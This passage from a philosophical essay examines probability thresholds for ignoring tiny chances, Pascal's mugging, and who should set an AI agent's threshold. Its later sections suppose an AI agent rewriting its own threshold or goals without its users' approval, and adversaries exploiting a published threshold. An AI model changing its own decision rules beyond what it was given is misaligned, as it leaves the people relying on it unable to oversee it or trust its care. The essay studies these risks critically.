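It is also unclear why the group's chance should matter to an individual. A comment on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post about Kosonen's work, objects that someone who cares only about welfare should compare the options available to her, and she can't choose what everyone else does. Kosonen considers a reply from evidential decision theory, which judges an option by the results one should expect on learning that one has chosen it. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to launch is evidence that the others will launch too. But this reply is weaker if people choose their own thresholds, because Frank's decision is then poor evidence about Ella's.

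Kosonen leaves open whether enough other people must also refrain from discounting. This matters when members of a group have different thresholds. Suppose there are only 1,000 operators, and each system has a 1 in 10 billion chance of success. If everyone launches, the group's chance is about 1 in 10 million. Nine hundred operators use Frank's threshold of 1 in a million, so they ignore that chance. The other hundred use a threshold of 1 in 50 million, so they take it into account. But if only those hundred launch, their combined chance is 1 in 100 million, which is below their threshold.

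If the hundred consider what the whole group could do, they launch, and together they give something up for a chance that each of them would ignore as a single gamble. If they consider only what the group will do, they don't launch, so the high thresholds of the nine hundred change what the hundred ought to do. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a threshold is a personal matter. An operator with Monton's threshold avoids the problem because she counts her own system's chance and launches regardless of what the others do.

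Kosonen uses the Asteroid case to defend longtermism. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says the strongest of three objections to longtermism based on discounting is that individuals make too little difference. Kosonen replies that if Collective Difference-Making is right, Shivani should count the chance that she and other donors have together. If it is wrong, discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid's impact, so we have less reason to discount.

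The second half of this reply is weaker than the first, because a discounter may decide that occasional Each-We Dilemmas are less bad than fanaticism. The first half also needs a way to tell which efforts should be counted together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* would count a $10 donation if it is part of a trillion-dollar strategy that reduces the risk appreciably, but would ignore a researcher's 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The researcher could answer that his work is part of the strategy too.

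### Choosing for someone else

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers how much risk we may take for another person. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice, even if you would use heat on your own shoulder, because you don't know that he would take the risk.

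Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone else, we should use their own risk attitude if we know it, and the most cautious reasonable one if we don't. Even if you learn that most people would risk the heat, you shouldn't use it on someone who might be in the minority. This differs from choosing ice cream for someone, where learning that most people prefer chocolate to vanilla gives you a reason to buy chocolate.

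The word "reasonable" restricts risk attitudes much as "within reason" restricts Monton's thresholds. Buchak thinks that a woman who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may have consistent preferences but gives too much weight to the worst case. There may be no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

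Buchak's rule is about risk attitudes, so applying it to thresholds is an inference. The first difficulty is that no single threshold is the most cautious in every case. Suppose a doctor has to choose for an unconscious patient whose threshold she doesn't know. If a painkiller has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing him, a low threshold is more cautious because she would count that risk. But a high threshold is more cautious if an experimental drug would make him sick and has a 1 in 10 million chance of curing him completely, because she would ignore that chance and spare him the sickness.

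Under the nearest equivalent to Buchak's rule, the doctor would ignore a possible benefit if its probability is below the highest permitted threshold, but a possible harm only if its probability is below the lowest. This seems sensible for the two drugs. But like ignoring only the luckiest outcomes, it could let a mugger take her patient's savings by threatening torture.

Deferring to a known threshold is simpler. If the patient told the doctor before his operation that he ignores risks below one in a million, she can use his threshold instead of her own. Mogensen compares imposing one's own risk attitude on someone to paternalism, and thinks it is in one way harder to justify than ordinary paternalism if one doesn't claim to know better. A permissivist doctor doesn't claim this, since she accepts that the patient's threshold is as rational as hers.

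But this argument rests on respect for people rather than on good results. Mogensen, citing Johanna Thoma's 2023 work, notes that on Buchak's theory, a person's risk attitude isn't about how good the outcomes are for them. So it is unclear why someone who cares only about producing good outcomes should defer to it. Likewise, the patient's threshold doesn't make his death any less bad for him, so a doctor who cares only about results needs some other reason to use it.

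When a decision affects many people, one can either assess each person's prospects using that person's own risk attitude and then combine the results, or add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and apply a single risk attitude to the totals. Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes favors the first method. In his example, two people both prefer one pair of gambles to another, although the total winnings are the same whichever ticket comes up. Only the first method favors the pair they prefer. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) makes the related objection that Buchak's approach can recommend choices that every rational individual affected would reject.

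The first method gives the wrong answer in Celebratory Gunfire when people ignore probabilities below a threshold. If everyone in the crowd uses Frank's threshold, each person's risk of injury is small enough to ignore, so the shot counts as better for each of them, even though it will probably injure somebody. This problem doesn't arise when one respects a single patient's threshold, only when one respects the separate thresholds of a large crowd.

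The second method needs one attitude for the whole group. Mogensen describes a proposal by Richard Pettigrew to average people's risk functions, giving more weight to cautious people. If we wrote Ella's and Frank's thresholds as risk functions and gave them equal weight, a 10^-12 chance of a benefit would count at half its probability, because Ella counts it in full and Frank ignores it. The chance of saving 10^16 lives would then be worth 5,000 lives, and the group would take it. With averaging, the group ignores only chances that every member ignores, so one person with a very low threshold could commit everyone else to long shots.

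Deferring to future people is harder. Buchak recommends great caution when a decision mainly affects them, since we don't know their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew argues that such caution could lead someone who wants to maximise total welfare to prefer human extinction, because the future might go terribly. Mogensen objects that whether many of these people exist depends on what we choose. A person who would exist in only some of a gamble's outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't work out how good the gamble is for them. If this is right, Shivani can't settle her threshold by deferring to the people her donation might bring into existence.

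Ella and Frank's case is easier if everyone they might save is already alive. The donors don't know these people's thresholds, and the people are the same whichever donor is choosing, so if Buchak's rule extends to thresholds, both donors should use the same cautious default. That default ignores benefits whose probability is below the highest permitted threshold, so both should save the ten. Ella may still use Monton's threshold when she gambles with her own money, but not when she makes this choice for others. A cautious risk attitude with no threshold can also favor saving the ten. With the risk function r(p) = p², the chance of saving 10^16 lives is worth only a hundred-millionth of a life.

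## Setting the threshold of an artificial agent

Ella and Frank each act on a threshold they adopted themselves. An artificial agent is a computer system that makes decisions without a person approving each one. A developer sets its threshold, the system acts on it for a user, and somebody else may suffer the consequences. Monton's phrase "subjective within reason" leaves open whose threshold the system should use.

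Suppose Grace uses an agent to run the equipment in her bakery. The agent calculates that an old gas oven has a 10^-7 chance of exploding this year and killing ten people, and that a one-dollar part would remove the danger. If it values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10. Grace ignores probabilities below 10^-6, so by her threshold the agent should not buy the part, but by the developer's threshold of 10^-9 it should. A permissivist who considers both thresholds rational can't choose between them by asking which is correct.

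The agent could use Grace's threshold, the developer's, one that a public authority sets for everybody, or one that it works out for itself.

### The user's threshold or the developer's

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), which OpenAI helped to fund, discusses the same choice for risk attitudes. It describes two ways of designing an agent. A proxy agent represents its user, so it should take the risks its user would take. An off-the-shelf tool only has to get good results, so its developer may set its risk attitude. Pension companies similarly put together conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios and let savers pick one.

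The paper is mainly about people who want to avoid the worst outcomes. It mentions people who ignore very unlikely outcomes, and cites Monton, but doesn't discuss how to set a threshold. Some of its arguments apply to thresholds better than others.

One argument for proxy agents is that people may care about risk itself. Suppose a cautious woman learns that her financial adviser gambled her retirement savings and won. She has lost no money, so she has a complaint only if she minds having her savings put at risk. This argument seems less persuasive for thresholds. Grace would surely be upset if her agent gave her savings to Pascal's mugger, but she would hardly feel betrayed to learn that it had spent a dollar guarding against a 10^-7 chance of an explosion.

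It would also be hard to find out Grace's threshold. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's choices between hypothetical lotteries are a poor basis for training an agent, because they depend too much on the stakes and how the question is framed. They have more confidence in people's reports of their general attitude to risk. But if Grace reports that she is fairly cautious, the agent still can't tell whether to use 10^-6 or 10^-12.

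A related problem is that users of off-the-shelf agents can't make an informed choice between very low thresholds by comparing track records. The authors recommend that developers publish these records, so that someone choosing between travel agents with different risk attitudes could compare how many flights each one missed. This works for ordinary risks. But suppose two agents use thresholds of 10^-9 and 10^-15 and each makes a million decisions. Even if every decision carries a risk that only the second agent counts, the chance that any of those risks ever materializes for the first agent is at most about 1 in 1,000, so the two records will almost certainly look the same.

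The user's choice also needs limits, since other people could die if Grace's oven explodes. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest guardrails, which would let an agent adopt its user's risk attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. They doubt, for example, that a developer could responsibly sell a financial assistant that would put all of a client's money into lottery tickets. Guardrails serve the same purpose as Monton's "within reason", but the developer now has to decide where the limits are.

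The developer could instead impose its own threshold. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers' attitudes to risk deserve some weight, because developers share responsibility for what their systems do. But that responsibility doesn't make the developer's threshold more rational than Grace's, and developers have their own interests. A developer that pays for precautions would save money by setting a high threshold, as the mine owner did by leaving his tunnel unrepaired. One that fears lawsuits might make the agent count every remote danger and ignore every remote benefit.

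Such an agent resembles one with the cautious default that follows from Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of strangers. Clatterbuck and colleagues question that rule because an overly cautious financial planner also harms clients, by depriving them of gains they would have wanted. They add that a developer who assumes losses matter more than missed gains is already cautious on the users' behalf. A default threshold therefore still reflects somebody's attitude to risk.

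### Standing in for one user or for many

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that how an artificial system should handle risk depends on whom it represents. If a system can't bear moral responsibility, it acts as a proxy for people who can. It may stand in for a low-level agent, such as the owner of a self-driving car, who would otherwise have made the decision herself. Or it may stand in for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls the choices of many systems at once. The moral proxy problem is deciding which of these agents the system should represent.

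In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many human coordinators would save the one, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But for a designer who has to decide a hundred such cases at once, the cautious policy looks unreasonable. It saves 100 people, whereas always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

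The same thing happens with self-driving cars. Suppose one has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. A human driver might reasonably stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, however, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

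Thoma concludes that a system standing in for its user should sometimes be risk-averse, or at least let the user adjust how it treats risk. A system standing in for a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each decision, because that almost certainly gives better results overall. Engineers usually aim to build systems that maximise the expected value of some measure of performance, and so tacitly treat them as standing in for designers or regulators.

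If every car follows its owner's wishes, more people will almost certainly die. If designers decide for everyone, companies or governments take over choices that individuals used to make and that reasonable people disagree about. An owner may also feel responsible for a death caused by a choice she would never have made. Sharing the responsibility doesn't solve the problem, since designers can fairly object to being held responsible for the total effect of users' caution, and users can object to sharing responsibility for a gamble that made sense only across thousands of cars.

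Thoma's examples don't involve tiny probabilities, and the argument for risk neutrality weakens as gambles become less likely to succeed. Thoma notes that a risk-neutral centre would still gamble if the chance of saving three fell to 34%, an expected 1.02 lives. Over a hundred rescues, though, gambling every time has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe choice. The designer would need to control about 27,000 rescues to be 99% sure of saving more people by gambling.

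When the probability is tiny, even that many rescues would make little difference. Suppose the alternative to saving one person is a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million. Taking the gamble every time would save twice as many people in expectation, but over 27,000 rescues there is only about a 2.7% chance that it would save anybody. The argument from large numbers therefore applies only if a designer controls enough independent decisions for some of the gambles to succeed. For *N* decisions, the argument weakens quickly at probabilities much below 1 in *N*. The designer is then in much the same position as an individual who faces a single gamble with a tiny probability, and has the same reasons for and against ignoring it.

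### A billion decisions

Scale matters more for dangers than for benefits, because one disaster may be enough. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster if every decision carries an independent risk that the system ignores because it is just below the threshold.

| Number of decisions | Threshold of 10^-9 | Threshold of 10^-12 | Monton's threshold, 5 × 10^-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million (one person's lifetime) | 0.29% | 1 in 345,000 | 1 in 700 million |
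| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 trillion | almost certain | 63% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 quadrillion | almost certain | almost certain | 39% |

The 63% figure comes from 1 − (1 − 10^-9)^1,000,000,000. Only decisions that carry this kind of risk count toward the billion, and most don't. But a widely used system could still reach a billion quickly, while one person making 100 such decisions a day would need more than 27,000 years.

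A threshold that is reasonable for Grace may therefore be far too high for a system with many copies. To keep the total chance of disaster below 1%, one person's threshold can be at most about 1 in 290 million. The limit falls to 1 in 100 billion for a billion decisions, and to 1 in a quadrillion for ten trillion.

One in a quadrillion is also the probability that Pascal gave to the mugger's promise. A system that makes more than ten trillion risky decisions therefore can't have a threshold that is both high enough to let it refuse the mugger and low enough to keep the chance of disaster acceptable. At a billion such decisions a day, it would make ten trillion in about 27 years.

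The developer can avoid the conflict by applying a threshold to the whole policy instead of to each decision. Ignoring ten trillion independent risks of one in a quadrillion leads to a 1% chance of disaster, which is too high to ignore, so the system should attend to those risks. It should refuse the muggers, because paying every mugger who tells the same story has only about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of gaining anything. The story is either true for all the copies or false for all of them.

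This is Kosonen's Collective Difference-Making applied to machines. It is easier to defend here because a developer actually chooses for all the copies and has some idea how many there are.

However, judging the whole policy has a serious weakness, because copies of one system may share a fault. Suppose a system has a 10^-9 chance of containing a fault that would cause a disaster at each of its billion decisions. The expected number of disasters is one, the same as with a billion independent risks of 10^-9 each, but the chance of any disaster is only 10^-9. A developer who ignores policy-wide probabilities below 10^-6 would guard against the independent risks but ignore the shared fault, even though it could cause a billion disasters. A threshold for many copies should therefore be low enough to count this kind of failure, which makes it harder to ignore other remote possibilities.

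If ten competing companies each keep their own systems' chance of disaster at 1%, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 9.6%. Each company can say its threshold is reasonable, just as each town council could when it approved the new chemical. A public authority could limit the total risk and divide that limit among the companies. The way these risks add up is a strong reason to prefer a public standard to the developer's judgment when a system endangers people who never agreed to use it.

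The authority doesn't need to set one threshold for everything. Grace could still tell her agent which remote chances to count when it manages her own savings. Her threshold would matter less for the oven, where other people's lives are at risk.

### The cost of a published threshold

If a public standard sets a system's threshold, people will usually know what the system ignores and can plan around it. They could try to get it to overlook a danger by keeping the probability of each part below the threshold. To get its money, they could describe an offer's payoff as slightly more probable than the threshold. The dealer in the Independence Money Pump also needs to know the threshold before choosing the odds. A method that works on one copy of the system may work on all of them.

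Keeping the threshold secret also has drawbacks. People who supervise a system need to know which dangers it won't respond to. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the driver supervising the car believed that an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer chose the threshold to save money. And anyone who can ask the system many questions may be able to estimate the threshold anyway.

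Making the threshold public can sometimes help, because a mugger who knows that a system will ignore his promise has no reason to make it. The system is also harder to exploit if it adds up related risks before comparing the total with the threshold, and if it estimates how likely an offer is to be genuine instead of accepting the stated odds. These two measures are useful whether or not the threshold is public, so a developer who relies on secrecy alone is taking an avoidable risk.

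### Deriving the threshold from reliability

An artificial agent may be able to derive a threshold from its own limitations, so that nobody needs to choose one. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that the agent should disregard any hypothesis less likely than a serious failure of its own reasoning or perception, for instance through faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception. If the agent seemed to find evidence for such a hypothesis, such a failure would be the better explanation. Razdan suggests that the probability of failure could be 10^-10 or less in a well-designed system.

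The work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, so its arguments need particularly careful checking. Its central idea is sensible. If an agent's sensors fail once in a million readings, a single reading shouldn't convince it of something with a prior probability of one in a trillion. This also gives the agent a reason to refuse Pascal's mugger that doesn't depend on how much he promises.

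But Razdan goes further and claims that no amount of evidence can ever make such a hypothesis more likely than a malfunction. Suppose an agent reads a randomly drawn twelve-digit number. Beforehand, each number had a probability of 10^-12, a hundred times lower than the agent's 10^-10 chance of malfunctioning. After a clear reading, the agent should still believe that this number came up. A malfunction could have produced any number, so the agent was much less likely to read this one if it malfunctioned than if this number was drawn. The claim holds only when the evidence is about as likely given a malfunction as it is given the unlikely hypothesis.

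The same lottery causes a problem for the proposed threshold. Razdan adopts Nicholas Smith's proposal, and reports that Smith lets the threshold vary but requires it to be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome. Every outcome in this lottery has a probability of 10^-12, so the threshold can be at most 10^-12. But Razdan's own rule requires it to be at least 10^-10, the chance of malfunction. No threshold meets both conditions. The proposal also discards outcomes one at a time, so it has the same problems as naive discounting.

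To measure the chance of malfunction, engineers also have to decide which faults count and whether to measure them per decision, per hour or per year. Buffon had the same difficulty when he based his threshold on the risk of dying within a day. Under Razdan's rule, a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of malfunctioning should ignore every danger less likely than that. An unreliable system would therefore ignore more dangers than a reliable one. Having a person check the unreliable system's decisions would be safer.

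Razdan suggests that groups of agents could use a lower threshold, because a majority of them is unlikely to fail at once. If three agents each have an independent 10^-5 chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10^-10. But if they are copies with the same fault, the chance stays near 10^-5, so consulting more copies may add little protection.

Even if all this can be fixed, people would still have to choose the threshold. Reliability sets only a minimum, and Razdan calls the threshold a "configurable safety parameter" that may be higher. Raising it protects the agent from more false promises but makes it ignore more real dangers, so choosing it means deciding how to balance the two. Razdan also says that rare catastrophes such as a nuclear meltdown call for separate safety analyses, which can use different thresholds that people would also have to choose. If a system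 with a threshold of 10^-10 made a billion decisions that each carried an ignored risk just below it, there would be nearly a 10% chance of disaster.

### An agent that can change its own threshold

An agent that can rewrite its own program might be able to change the threshold that its developer gave it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that a rational agent would change its utility function only if the change looked better by its current one. An agent that wanted paperclips would usually not make itself want thumbtacks instead, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

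The same reasoning seems at first to imply that an agent would keep its threshold constant. An agent with a threshold of 10^-9 has no reason to lower it for the sake of a 10^-12 chance, since it ignores that chance. Nor would it want to raise the threshold, because Schoenfield's argument applies to it as it did to Dana.

But the agent may favor a lower threshold if it considers all its future decisions together. Suppose it expects to make a billion decisions, each with an independent risk of disaster just below 10^-9. It ignores each risk, but together they have about a 63% chance of causing a disaster, which is too high for it to ignore. So even under its current threshold, it has a good reason to use a lower one in future.

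Suppose the agent lowers its threshold to 10^-18. The risks it would still ignore could add up to a probability of about 10^-9. That is far above the new threshold, so the agent counts this total as well, and if the possible disaster is bad enough, it has a reason to lower the threshold again. This can repeat, bringing the agent closer and closer to ignoring nothing. A developer who wanted to prevent fanaticism could end up with a fanatical agent even if nobody tampered with it.

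The agent could stop this by keeping a fixed threshold for whole policies and changing only its threshold for single decisions. If it ignored policy-wide risks below 10^-9, it would have no reason to lower its threshold below 10^-18 for each of a billion decisions. Somebody would still have to choose the fixed threshold and prevent the agent from changing it.

Miller and colleagues also think that an agent might change its goals to influence how others treat it, if others can at least partly observe the change. In their story, an artificial agent makes itself strongly averse to giving in to blackmail and lets potential blackmailers know. Similarly, an agent might raise its threshold so that muggers stop approaching it. But if it raised the threshold for dangers as well as promises, it would become less careful about accidents, and the people who relied on it might not find out in time.

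Permissivism doesn't rule out these changes if every threshold is within the permitted range. But people who use the agent have agreed, at most, to the threshold it had when they started using it. Even if its new threshold is rational, the agent shouldn't apply it to other people's affairs without their approval.

### How present systems treat unlikely outcomes

All this assumes that an artificial agent has a threshold that somebody can set. It is easy to give one to a program that lists possible outcomes and calculates their probabilities. But many current agents run on language models, which developers train without writing in an explicit utility function. These models usually contain no number that corresponds to a threshold, though developers can influence how a model treats unlikely outcomes through training or instructions, or use a separate program to check its plans.

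*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) follows up the work on risk alignment by testing what models choose. In the basic test, a model chooses between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers vary the fixed number to find where the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount. With the amounts offered, a risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5 tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, so these OpenAI models became less cautious from one generation to the next.

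Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. In support, they found that earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for example by letting them reason before answering. Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the trend. It was more cautious, and its answers to the same question varied more than those of the three other leading models in that test. (Mikaelson and colleagues once call it more stable, which seems to be a slip, since their figures measure variation.) Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose.

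Some models also treated other people's risks differently from their own. Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a human. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a human. This is roughly what Buchak's rule would recommend. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 whether it was choosing for itself, a human or another AI system.

Both models also gave up a larger share of a gamble's expected value for certainty as that value rose from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5's share rose from about 5% to about 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8%. So even a model that is risk-neutral about tokens doesn't simply maximise expected dollars.

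None of these gambles involved a small probability. Newer models would be vulnerable to Pascal's Mugging if they also calculated expected value when the odds were one in a trillion, but their choices at even odds don't show that they do. Mikaelson and colleagues call for tests with very low probabilities of extreme results. They also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it will do as an agent.

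*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that, in one gambling task, models underestimated the probability of unlikely events more than people did. This makes a model less responsive to long shots, but it isn't the same as a threshold, because the model can still give those events some weight. The GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while the Claude and DeepSeek models were strongly risk-seeking.

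*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests 28 language models on the St. Petersburg game. It also asks models to reason as a human would, and compares models before and after they are trained to follow instructions. Its premise is that a model can give a human-like answer without a human-like reason for it. The price a model offers to play is therefore as doubtful a guide to its threshold as a person's price is to theirs, and the model may also just be repeating what people usually offer.

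There may be no single rule behind a model's choices. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory, which describes how people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, often predicted language models' choices. But the scenario and its wording explained much of the variation. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory fitted the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google. Newer models may behave differently.

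If a model's choices depend on how the prompt is worded, it may take a one-in-a-billion chance into account in one conversation and ignore it in another. A developer could instruct it to ignore everything below one in a billion, but Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that models tend to apply instructions too broadly. The model would also have to estimate very small probabilities accurately enough to apply the threshold. If it can't reliably distinguish 10^-8 from 10^-10, a threshold of 10^-9 won't determine which of those chances it ignores.
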